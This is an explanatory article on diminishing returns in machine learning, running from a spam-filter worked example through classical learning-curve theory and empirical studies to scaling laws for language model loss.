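# Diminishing returns to data and scale in classical machine learning and large language models

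## What it means for performance to improve sublinearly

Machine learning systems improve with more data, larger models and more computation, but people describe the same progress in opposite ways. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, covered an expert panel's review of the field under the headline that scaling "is running out of road". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI's scaling laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" as computing power grows.

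This disagreement is partly about facts, but a good part of it comes from people using words like "exponential" and "diminishing returns" to describe different quantities.

### Examples, parameters, compute and loss

Consider a filter that sorts email into spam and legitimate mail. Its developers start with a *model*, a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers called *parameters*. A training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the formula's answers better match the labels on *training examples*, which here are messages that a person has already labelled. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations).

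The filter needs to work well on messages it has not seen before. Its *error* is the share of these messages it gets wrong, and its *accuracy* is the share it gets right. *Loss* is a more general measure that gives each prediction a penalty and averages the penalties over many cases. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss equals the error.

Language models need a different penalty, because their basic task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and there are usually several reasonable candidates. Their standard loss is the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39, using natural logarithms, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a loss of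 about 0.69. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), treats perplexity as an equivalent measure. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so these two models have perplexities of 4 and 2. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this loss as a measure of how well a model can compress text before the later stage of training that teaches it to write code or to be a helpful assistant. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, called the *irreducible loss*. Any loss above that level is the *reducible loss*.

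A *learning curve* plots performance on new cases against the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an average:

R̄(n) = E[ R(A(Sₙ)) ]

Here Sₙ is a random training set of n examples, A is the learning procedure, and R is the expected loss of the resulting model on new data. In practice this means training the model afresh on many sets of the same size and averaging the results, since any single set may be unrepresentative. Many researchers also use "learning curve" for a different plot, which shows performance against the number of passes through the data within one training run. Viering and Loog call that a training curve.

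### One filter, two measures

Suppose the spam filter has an error of 20% after 1,000 training examples, and that its error halves every time the number of examples quadruples. Then

error(n) = 20% × √(1,000 / n)

and the first few quadruplings go like this:

| Training examples | Error | Accuracy | Accuracy points gained per 1,000 added examples | Cases per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 80% | | 5 |
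| 4,000 | 10% | 90% | 3.33 | 10 |
| 16,000 | 5% | 95% | 0.42 | 20 |
| 64,000 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 0.05 | 40 |

Returns to a resource *diminish* when each additional unit adds less than the one before. Accuracy fits this definition because a thousand extra messages add 3.33 percentage points at the start but only 0.05 by the end. Growth is *sublinear* when multiplying the resource by some factor multiplies the output by a smaller factor. Accuracy fits this definition too, since quadrupling the data raises it from 80% to 90%, a factor of only 1.125.

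The last column gives the average number of messages the filter handles per mistake. This is one divided by the error, or 5 × √(n / 1,000), so it grows as the square root of the data. That growth is also sublinear, with a thousand extra examples adding 1.67 messages per mistake in the first step, 0.83 in the second and 0.42 in the third. But the returns diminish far more gently than they do for accuracy, there is no apparent upper limit, and each quadrupling of the data adds more than the previous one. Someone who saw only the accuracy column might conclude that the filter had little room left to improve, but the last column gives no reason to think so.

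### Four shapes and how they look on a chart

Viering and Loog catalogue more than a dozen formulas that researchers have fitted to learning curves. The formulas in the table below are enough for most purposes. They describe how error falls as the number of examples, n, grows. The constants a, b and c are positive, and c is the error floor in the two rows that have one.

| Shape | Formula | Linear axes | Logarithmic x-axis only | Both axes logarithmic |
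|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | a·n^(−b) | Steep, then ever flatter | Curved, flattening | Straight line with slope −b |
| Power law with a floor | c + a·n^(−b) | Steep, then level at c | Curved, levelling at c | Nearly straight, then bending to level at c |
| Logarithm | c − a·log n | Steep, then ever flatter, with no floor | Straight line | Bends downward ever more steeply |
| Exponential approach to a floor | c + a·e^(−bn) | Quick fall, then level at c | Level, then a drop, then level at c | Level, then a drop, then level at c |

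In a *power law*, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. The spam filter follows a power law with a *scaling exponent* b of one half. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) describes an early example from manufacturing. In 1936, the engineer T. Wright noticed that each doubling of an aircraft factory's cumulative output cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. Halving the error takes four times the data when the exponent is one half, but 1,024 times the data when it is one tenth. Researchers have measured small exponents for language models.

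*Logarithmic returns* mean that multiplying the resource by a fixed factor always adds the same amount to the score. If the filter had followed this rule from its first two measurements, its accuracy would have risen from 80% to 90%, then 100%, then an impossible 110%. Viering and Loog distrust logarithmic fits to any bounded measure, however well they match the observed data, because the measure must eventually reach its limit. They raise this objection to a study in which Sun and colleagues reported that precision on a large internal Google image dataset rose with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

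An *exponential approach to a floor* is much faster than either. Each time a fixed number of examples is added, the gap to the floor shrinks by a fixed fraction. If a filter had a floor of zero and its error halved with every further 1,000 messages, the error would fall from 20% at 1,000 messages to 2.5% at 4,000, whereas the filter in the worked example needs 64,000 messages to reach 2.5%.

An exponential learning curve is a very good one, but "exponential" is also used to describe logarithmic returns, which are poor, because a steady rise in the score then requires an exponential rise in resources. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) uses the word in this second sense to describe a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model. The model's accuracy on competition mathematics rises in a straight line, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies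 the compute by the same factor.

On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the spam filter's error is a straight line, so its improvement doesn't seem to slow down. Viering and Loog recommend these axes, since linear ones can hide small but real gains and a straight line makes departures from a power law easy to spot. But the slope is meaningful only if readers check the numbers on the axes. Forethought complains that OpenAI's well-known 2020 scaling charts rescale the axes so that each line runs from corner to corner. Any power law would look the same on a chart scaled this way.

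### Ceilings and changes of scale

At 97.5% accuracy, the filter can gain at most 2.5 more points, however many training examples are added. Its gain per thousand examples, or per quadrupling of the data, therefore cannot stay above any fixed amount for long. This limit exists because the score stops at 100%, and it applies however the filter learns. A curve that flattens just below 100% is thus weak evidence that the learner has run into difficulty. A curve that flattened at 70% would be stronger evidence, although the test could still be the cause if many of its official answers were wrong.

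Re-expressing a score can turn diminishing returns into increasing returns. The faster filter's error halves with every additional 1,000 messages. Over equal steps of data, its accuracy goes from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%, which shows diminishing returns, while its cases per error go from 5 to 10, 20 and 40, which shows increasing returns. If error instead follows a power law, falling in proportion to n^-b, then cases per error grow as n^b, and their curve bends downward if b is below one, is straight if b equals one, and bends upward if b is above one.

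In Novikov's example from human learning, the time someone needs for a task often falls exponentially toward a minimum as they practise. Their speed, the reciprocal of time, then follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that first accelerates and then levels off. The turning point comes when the time has dropped to twice its minimum, so a learner who starts out slower than that will seem to improve faster and faster at first. Scoring each attempt as right or wrong, with an arbitrary cut-off, can also create an S-shape. Novikov regards such curves as artefacts of the measurement scale.

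Taking the reciprocal of the error rate does not always remove the ceiling on performance. Suppose that 1% of messages are so ambiguous that no filter could classify them correctly, and that only the remaining error follows the square-root rule. The error at 64,000 examples is then about 3.4% instead of 2.5%, and the number of cases per error can never exceed 100.

Whether returns diminish depends on how performance is measured, and the choice of measure needs a practical reason because any steadily rising curve can be straightened by changing the scale. Squaring the filter's cases per error, for example, gives 25, 100, 400 and 1,600, which is exactly proportional to the data, but nobody has a use for that quantity, as they do for accuracy or cases per error. A user who gets 1,000 messages a month and loses a minute to each mistake saves 100 minutes a month from the first quadrupling of the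 data, 50 from the second and 25 from the third. Accuracy is the right measure for that user, and the returns do diminish. An office that wants to leave the filter running unattended cares about the number of cases between mistakes, which doubles each time. Whether capability in general has a natural unit is a harder question. Forethought re-expresses language model loss as its reciprocal and still finds very poor returns to compute, so a change of scale like this does not always make returns look good.

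### Returns to resources and progress over time

A learning curve relates error to the amount of data, so the same curve can produce different rates of progress over time, depending on how fast the data grows. If the spam filter's developers quadruple their data every year, its error halves and its cases per error double each year, so cases per error grow exponentially over time. If they instead add 1,000 messages a year, cases per error go from 5 to 7.1, 8.7 and 10, taking three years to double instead of one.

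If a resource grows exponentially over time, a measure that rises as a power law in that resource also grows exponentially, while a measure that rises logarithmically with it grows by a constant amount per year. This is probably the most charitable way to read Amodei's sentence. A power law in computing power is not exponential in computing power, but it is exponential in time if computing power keeps multiplying. Forethought cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and concludes that AI progress is impressive as a function of time but unimpressive as a function of resources.

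The "running out of road" argument is largely about a separate issue, the supply of resources. According to Constantin, the Stanford panel's concern is that new high-quality data are growing scarce and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. If the spam filter's developers could find only 64,000 labelled messages, progress from data would stop there, even though the shape of the learning curve would not have changed. The panel's takeaways, which Smith (2026) lists in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, can therefore include both constraints on scaling and an unprecedented pace of development without contradiction.

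Progress over time can also make returns look better than they are. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the same data to support the claim in its title, which seems right as a statement about pace. But dates alone cannot show whether the sevenfold faster decline came from better returns on each unit of compute or from much more compute at the old returns.

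### Diminishing returns and disappointing returns

In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that an OpenAI model known internally as Orion had fallen short of the company's hopes. In Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, the economist Scott Sumner took this as support for his suspicion that training data has diminishing returns. In his example, someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks and then reads a hundred more will not know ten times as much economics, and probably not even twice as much.

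The writer gwern replied that this was true and that everyone in the field should already have known it. Returns had diminished from the beginning, and researchers had measured the decline and used the resulting power laws to design their models. The news would matter only if performance were worse than those laws predicted. A one-line note on gwern's site, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, accordingly defines the complaint as "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws".

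The power law predicts that the spam filter will have an error of 1.25% when trained on 256,000 examples. If the developers measure that error, returns have diminished as expected, but an error of 2% would be worse than predicted and would need an explanation.

With Orion, the public could not tell which of these had happened. Gwern wrote that the training run might have failed for technical reasons, that the model might have predicted text as well as expected without doing better on benchmarks, or that it might have done better on benchmarks without users finding it more useful. The public also did not know how much larger the training run had been. Earlier generations of GPT models had each used around a hundred times more compute than the last, and gwern wrote that subtle gains would be no surprise after only a tenfold increase.

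## Learning curves in classical supervised learning

Telling expected returns from disappointing ones, as gwern tried to do with Orion, requires a curve to compare the results with. According to Viering and Loog, the theoretical study of such curves goes back at least to 1965, and most of it concerns a simpler setting than language modelling. The task is fixed, and the learner gets n training examples, drawn independently from the same source as the cases it will face later. It then picks one rule from a fixed set of candidates, called a *class*. For the spam filter, the class might contain every rule that adds up a score for each word in a message and compares the total with a cut-off.

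### Why a fixed class levels off

The expected error of the chosen rule is a sum of three parts:

expected error = Bayes error + approximation error + estimation error

The *Bayes error* is the lowest error any rule could have, given that some cases are ambiguous. The *approximation error* is the extra error of the best rule in the class the learner chooses from. The *estimation error* is the further error from choosing a rule based on only n examples, since the rule that performs best on them is usually not the best in the class. More examples reduce only the estimation error, so the learning curve levels off at the sum of the other two.

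Suppose the Bayes error for spam classification is 1%. The best rule in a simple class, which scores words one at a time, has an error of 4%, and the class's estimation error is 20/n. The best rule in a flexible class, which also looks at combinations of words, reaches 1%, but the class contains many more candidate rules, so its estimation error is 80/n.

| Training examples | Error, simple class | Error, flexible class |
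|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 8,000 | 4.25% | 2% |
| 64,000 | 4.03% | 1.13% |

If developers stayed with the simple class, their error would level off at 4%, and more data would not lower it. They might wrongly conclude that data had stopped helping in general, when three of those four percentage points come from their choice of class.

### Two standard rates

We can calculate how fast the estimation error falls for a class with a finite number of rules, M, if we assume that the learner picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training examples. This method is called *empirical risk minimisation*.

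Take a single rule first. Its training error is an average of n independent zeros and ones, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such an average lies further than t from its true value to 2e^(−2nt²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the M rules is at most M times as large. Setting 2M·e^(−2nt²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

t = √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

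So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's training error is within t of its true error. Training error may understate the chosen rule's true error by up to t and overstate the best rule's by up to t. The chosen rule's true error therefore exceeds the best rule's by at most 2t, a bound that shrinks as 1/√n.

A better rate is available if some rule in the class makes no mistakes at all. The learner can then discard any rule after a single mistake. A rule whose true error is above ε gets n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). Multiplying by M and setting the result equal to δ gives

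ε = ln(M/δ) / n

which shrinks as 1/n. With a million candidate rules and δ = 5%, the two bounds are:

| Training examples | Excess error, general case | Error, if some rule is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.7 points | 1.68% |
| 4,000 | 9.4 points | 0.42% |
| 16,000 | 4.7 points | 0.11% |
| 64,000 | 2.3 points | 0.03% |

Quadrupling the data halves the bound in the middle column and quarters the one on the right. The middle bound falls more slowly because it allows for noisy data, where even the best rule makes mistakes. The learner then has to compare error rates, and the sampling error of a rate falls only as 1/√n. Increasing the size of the class, M, raises the bounds slowly because they depend on M only through its logarithm. With a trillion rules instead of a million, the right-hand bound for 1,000 examples rises from 1.68% to 3.06%.

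Most useful classes are infinite, so M cannot measure their size. The usual replacement is the *VC dimension* (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs on a line, which label everything above some point 1 and everything below it 0, have a VC dimension of one because they can give a single point either label but cannot label the lower of two points 1 and the higher one 0. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) recounts that when some rule in the class is perfect, the best worst-case error is proportional to the VC dimension divided by n. In the noisy case the worst-case rate is again 1/√n. If the VC dimension is infinite, there is no worst-case guarantee in either case.

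### Faster and slower rates

These rates are for the share of wrong answers. Cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, behaves differently. Amari and Murata showed in 1993, in work that Viering and Loog review, that a model with d parameters, fitted by maximum likelihood, has an expected loss of about

H₀ + d/(2n)

for large n, where H₀ is the irreducible loss. With 100 parameters, the reducible loss is 0.05 after 1,000 examples and 0.005 after 10,000. The 1/n rate holds even though the labels are noisy. Near its minimum the loss is shaped like the bottom of a bowl, so a parameter error of order 1/√n costs only its square. The training loss is lower than H₀ by the same d/(2n), which makes the gap between training and test loss about d/n. If no setting of the parameters fits the truth, H₀ becomes the loss of the closest available model, and an effective number of parameters replaces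 d.

Returns are far worse when the learner knows almost nothing about the form of the answer. Suppose it must estimate a numerical quantity that depends on d inputs (d now counts inputs, not parameters), each between 0 and 1, and that it may assume only that the quantity varies smoothly. It can cut the space of inputs into cubes of side h and predict, in each cube, the average of the training values found there. The quantity varies by an amount of order h within a cube, which costs a squared error of order h². Each cube holds about n·h^d examples, so the noise left after averaging costs about 1/(n·h^d). Small cubes reduce the h² cost and large cubes reduce the noise. The best compromise makes the two costs equal, at h = n^(−1/(2+d)), and the squared error then falls as n^(−2/(2+d)). If the quantity has s derivatives, the learner can fit a polynomial in each cube instead of an average, and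 the rate becomes

n^(−2s/(2s+d))

No method has a better worst-case rate. For a function with two derivatives and one input, the exponent is 0.8, and halving the error takes 2.4 times the data. With 20 inputs, the exponent is one sixth and halving the error takes 64 times the data. With 100 inputs, it takes 67 million times as much. This is one form of the *curse of dimensionality*.

Cover and Hart's result on the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example, is at the other extreme. If two types of message are equally common, and every message is more similar to all those of its own type than to any of the other, the rule errs only when all n training examples are of the opposite type to the new message. Its expected error is therefore 2^(−n), which is about 0.1% after ten examples and one in a million after twenty.

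The same rule has a quite different curve when the types overlap. In a case that Peterson worked out, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an input x belongs to one of the types with probability x. The expected error is then

1/3 + (3n+5) / (2(n+1)(n+2)(n+3))

which approaches 33.3% as a power law, while the Bayes error of this problem is 25%. So the shape of the curve belongs to the pair of learner and problem, not to the learner alone.

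### Why a bound is not a learning curve

Viering and Loog warn against reading the 1/n and 1/√n bounds as predictions of the shape of a learning curve. A learning curve follows one source of data as n grows, but a worst-case bound takes the worst source for each n, and that source may differ from one n to the next.

The difference can be large. Suppose a share ε of all messages is an unusual kind of newsletter, and the filter misclassifies these until its training set includes one. Its expected error after n examples is ε(1−ε)^n. If ε is 1%, the error is 0.37% after 100 examples and about 0.00004% after 1,000. But the share that causes the most error after 1,000 examples is about 0.1%, and that error is 0.037%. For any n, the worst share is 1/(n+1) and causes an error of about 0.37/n, so the worst case follows a power law even though the curve for each fixed share is exponential.

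Bousquet and colleagues developed a theory of learning curves for individual data sources. They fix a class of prediction rules and look for one learning algorithm that achieves a given rate on every source for which the class contains rules with error arbitrarily close to zero. The constants in the rate may differ from source to source, which a worst-case bound doesn't allow. They proved that for every nontrivial class, the best achievable rate is exponential, 1/n, or arbitrarily slow.

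A game between a learner and an opponent distinguishes the three rates. The opponent names a case, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent declares the prediction wrong, provided that some rule in the class still fits all the labels declared so far. If the opponent can continue forever, the class has an *infinite Littlestone tree*, and no algorithm can guarantee an exponential rate. The class of cut-offs anywhere on a line has such a tree, because the opponent can keep naming a point in the middle of the remaining interval. Cut-offs at whole numbers do not, because a learner can predict 0 until its first mistake, which shows that the cut-off lies at or below some whole number and leaves finitely many candidates. Rates become arbitrarily slow if the opponent can present one case, then two together, then three, and so on without end, with every pattern of labels possible in every round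 (an *infinite VCL tree*).

Even when learning is "arbitrarily slow", there is an algorithm whose error goes to zero on every such source, but nobody can guarantee in advance how quickly.

That theory covers problems in which the class contains all but perfect rules. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, extended it to noisy labels, where the quantity of interest is the excess over the best error in the class. The same two trees decide the matter:

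| Class | Example | Best rate without noise | Best rate with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Any list of a million rules | Exponential | Exponential |
| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | Whole-number cut-offs | Exponential | Just short of exponential |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | Cut-offs anywhere on a line | 1/n | Faster than 1/√n, by no fixed margin |
| Infinite VCL tree | All (measurable) rules | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

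Achieving these rates can require specially designed algorithms, because ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM) does worse on some classes. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, found that with noisy labels ERM's rate can be exponential, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow.

This classification is less useful to a practitioner than it seems, because the rates describe what happens eventually. For a finite class of M rules that includes a perfect one, the exponential guarantee comes from the bound M(1−ε)^n, where n is the number of training examples and ε is the smallest nonzero error of any rule in the class. With a million rules and an ε of 0.01%, the bound stays above one, and is therefore uninformative, until n reaches about 138,000. Over the range that someone actually measures, the curve could look like a power law.

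### The shapes that researchers have measured

One early experiment agrees well with the theory. Cohn and Tesauro trained neural networks on four artificial problems that the networks could represent perfectly. According to Viering and Loog, exponentials fitted best on the two problems with binary inputs, and power laws fitted best on those with real-valued inputs, although it was not always clear that one fit was significantly better. A fixed number of binary inputs allows only finitely many distinct rules, so one would expect an exponential on the binary problems.

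Results on real datasets are less tidy, and much of the evidence concerns C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, which classify a case by applying a sequence of tests to it. Frey and Fisher (1999), in *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, trained C4.5 on increasing amounts of data from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. A power law fit best on 12 of their 14 datasets, even though their formula had no error floor. They proposed using the fitted curve to estimate how much data a user would need to reach an acceptable error rate.

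Brumen, Rozman and colleagues (2014), in *Best-Fit Learning Curve Model for the C4.5 Algorithm*, ran a much larger test and got the opposite answer. For each of 121 datasets, they started the curve at 50 examples and added ten at a time, measuring the error at every size by tenfold cross-validation (training on nine tenths of the sample, testing on the rest, and rotating). They fitted a power law, an exponential, a logarithm and a straight line to each curve, then dropped 35 datasets where the formulas didn't describe the curve significantly. Among the other 86, the exponential had the smallest fitting error in 64, the power law in 13, the straight line in 6 and the logarithm in 3.

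Part of the same group later reversed this result. In *Overview of Machine Learning Process Modelling*, Brumen, Černezel and Bošnjak (2021) assembled 130 datasets and tested neural networks, naïve Bayes and support vector machines as well as decision trees. They increased the sample size in larger steps of 25 examples, because smaller steps had produced many erratic curves, and kept the proportions of the labels constant in every sample. This time the power law was best both at describing the curves and at predicting the later part of a curve from the earlier part. The earlier count of 64 to 13 is therefore weak evidence about the true shape of learning curves, since the result depends so much on the study's design. The margins were also often slim. On a letter-recognition dataset of about 20,000 examples in the 2014 study, the power law accounted for 98% of the variation and the exponential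 for 90%, while on a smaller set of vowel sounds the figures were 87% and 95%.

Averaging can also produce a power law that none of the individual curves follows. Novikov shows that a mixture of exponential curves with suitably varied rates is a power law.

If one assumes that learning curves follow a power law with a floor, the exponent varies considerably between methods. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026) reports 1,648 fitted curves from 127 graduate students, who each ran the same protocol on three of 18 datasets with between 303 and about 54,000 rows. The median exponent among the good fits was 0.495, close to the one half of the noisy worst case. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since Ding measured ranking quality and prediction error on numerical targets, not the share of wrong answers. The median was 0.325 for random forests, 0.48 for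 boosted trees and 0.83 for linear and logistic regression. At these exponents, halving the error above the floor would take about 8.4, 4.2 and 2.3 times the data, respectively.

A simple model can have a steep learning curve (a large exponent) and still end up with more error than boosted trees, as Ding found on several classification tasks. The fits warrant some caution because each used seven points to estimate three free parameters, and Ding didn't compare other curve shapes. Students following the same instructions also got exponents that typically differed by about 14%.

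The ranking of simple and flexible methods often reverses as data accumulate, as it did for the two spam filters at 2,000 messages. *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003) compared the learning curves of the two methods on 36 datasets and found that they crossed in 15. Logistic regression was generally better with few examples and decision trees with many. A comparison at a single training size can therefore favor a method that does worse at larger sizes.

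In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) trained several standard learners on up to a billion words. At the time, most researchers developed and compared their methods on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions were available online. The task was to decide which of two or more easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", belongs in a sentence. It needed no manual labeling, since ordinary edited text already contains the right word. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the corpus size and was still rising at a billion words. The ranking of the methods at a million words did not reliably predict their ranking on larger corpora.

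Accuracy cannot keep growing logarithmically, for the reason Viering and Loog give, but the experiment did show that researchers had been working on the steep part of the curve and mistaking it for the whole curve. Something similar holds for tables of business data today. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained boosted trees and neural networks on eight tasks with 10,000 to about ten million examples. On many tasks the error was still falling at the largest sizes, though on a financial forecasting task it had largely levelled off at a million. Different methods tended to share an exponent within a task, so a better method lowered the curve without making it steeper. Deep networks for language and images show the same pattern, usually with smaller exponents.

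### Curves that get worse with more data

In all the shapes so far, the error never rises as data are added and the returns diminish, but neither property is guaranteed. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested for both in a database of learning curves for 28 learners on 265 classification datasets. They averaged each curve over 25 repetitions and counted a violation only if it passed a strict significance test.

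On a carefully selected subset of 72 datasets, 11.1% of the curves had a stretch where the error rose, 10.3% violated diminishing returns, and 14.3% did one or both. On all 265 datasets, the combined share was 14.4%. Applying the same test to an older database with fewer points per curve gave 8.1%.

A few learners produce most of the ill-behaved curves. The share of ill-behaved curves was 1.5% for decision trees, 1.9% for gradient boosting and 3.0% for random forests, but 27.9% for a standard neural network, 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis and 58.1% for one type of support vector machine. The overall 14% therefore depends on which learners the database includes, and someone who uses tree ensembles will rarely see an ill-behaved curve. Yan and colleagues used default settings throughout, and tuning might remove some of the ill-behaved curves. Putting all inputs on a common scale fixed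 most of the neural network's ill-behaved curves but few of the other learners'.

In 4.4% of the curves, the error fell, rose to a peak and fell again. The classic case is a linear classifier trained on about as many examples as it has inputs. It has just enough weights to fit every training label exactly, including the noise, and small errors in its estimates of how the inputs vary together cause large errors in its weights. Beyond that point, more data average out the noise. Researchers now often call this pattern *double descent*. Penalising large weights can remove the peak, but Viering and Loog note that the result is very sensitive to the size of the penalty.

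Another 7.1% of the curves *dipped*, meaning that performance improved at first, then deteriorated and had not recovered by the last measurement. Some might have recovered with more data, but in theory a dip can be permanent. A permanent dip requires a class of rules that doesn't contain the right one and a learner that minimises something other than the measure used to judge it. Many classifiers minimise a smooth substitute for the error rate, because the error rate is hard to minimise. With unlimited data, such a classifier chooses the best rule by the substitute measure, which may have a high error rate, whereas with little data it sometimes chooses a rule with a lower error rate by chance.

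Even a learner that applies Bayes' rule correctly can get worse on a particular problem as it sees more data. In an example from Viering and Loog, the learner estimates a coin's chance of heads, starting with every value equally likely. Its first prediction is 50%, which is correct for a fair coin and gives the lowest possible cross-entropy, 0.693. After one toss the prediction moves to one third or two thirds, and the expected loss rises to 0.752. With further tosses the loss falls back towards 0.693 but stays above it, so for this coin the learner predicts best with no data. Averaged over all the coins that the starting assumption allows, the expected loss never rises with more tosses.

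A developer can guard against such setbacks by keeping the old model until a new one, trained on more data, does significantly better on held-out cases. Theorists have proved that any learner can be modified so that its error rate improves steadily, though simple versions of the safeguard may slow learning.

Held-out cases help only if they resemble the cases the model will be used on. Classical supervised learning assumes this resemblance, but in most of the eight tasks that Rubachev and colleagues studied, the test cases come from a later period than the training data. When they tuned neural networks on held-out cases from the training period, more data kept improving results for that period, but on several tasks it worsened results on the later cases, starting at around a million examples. When they tuned on more recent cases instead, results on the later cases generally held steady or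 improved as the data grew.

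## How language model loss falls with parameters, data and compute

The classical curves mostly describe a learner of fixed size trained on a limited set of labelled examples. Developers can instead enlarge a deep network as the data grow, so approximation error need not set a floor on its loss. A language model also needs no separate labels, because the next token in any text is the right answer. Its loss depends on the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and the available compute, which limits both.

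### Measurements before 2020

In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained image networks on up to 300 million automatically labelled pictures, when the usual dataset had about one million. They then adapted the networks to other tasks, such as locating objects in photographs. Performance on these tasks grew logarithmically with the amount of training data, a pattern that Viering and Loog distrust. Larger networks gained more from the extra data. On one object-detection benchmark, a 152-layer network gained 3% and a 50-layer network gained 1.87%. An earlier study had found that performance levelled off at 100 million images, which Sun and colleagues attributed mainly to its smaller networks.

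In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues ran a broader test that used about 50 years of GPU time. They trained networks on subsets of a dataset, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model size for each subset. Error fell as a power law of dataset size in all four fields they studied, but the exponents varied widely. The last column below is calculated from the exponents.

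| Task | Measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, by word | Cross-entropy | 0.066 | 39,000 times |
| Language modelling, by character | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Translation | Errors per token | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | Errors per character | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Image classification | Cross-entropy | 0.35 | 7 times |

Language models had the smallest exponents, far below the 0.5 or 1 predicted by classical theory. Two quite different network designs for word prediction had exponents within about 1% of each other, much as different methods tended to have similar exponents on tabular data. The exponent changed with the choice of measure. For the same image networks, it was 0.31 when only the first guess counted and 0.49 when any of five guesses could be right.

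### What a tenfold increase buys

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the language measurements to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the tables that represent individual tokens, and were trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They fitted a separate power law relating loss to each resource when the other resources were not the bottleneck.

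| Resource | Exponent | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, optimally divided | 0.050 | 11% | 1,000,000 times |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | 9,100 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 20% | 1,500 times |

If a model has a loss of 3.00, ten times the compute brings it to 2.67 and a hundred times brings it to 2.38. The second tenfold increase adds ten times as much compute as the first but reduces the loss slightly less.

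These formulas include no minimum loss, so they imply that the loss would approach zero with unlimited resources. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling off in their data but knew it must happen eventually, because text is partly unpredictable. They also noticed that beyond about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, their compute formula predicted a lower loss than their data formula allowed. The two formulas crossed at a loss of about 1.7, and they conjectured that this might be roughly the irreducible loss of language, though the position of the crossing was uncertain by a factor of ten either way.

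### A formula with a floor

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and fitted a single formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The three terms correspond to the three parts of expected error in classical learning. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained transformer with only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

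Training takes about 6ND operations. Each parameter needs a multiplication and an addition for every token, and the calculation of how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. For a fixed amount of compute, a larger model therefore gets fewer tokens, and the loss is lowest where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out this derivation and notes that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute, because α and β are nearly equal. With ten times the compute, the model should then be about 3.2 times as large and trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the earlier group's use of the same learning-rate schedule for every run. The learning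 rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and a model does best if the rate has fallen by the end of training. Losses measured partway through a long run were therefore higher than a short run could have reached with its own schedule.

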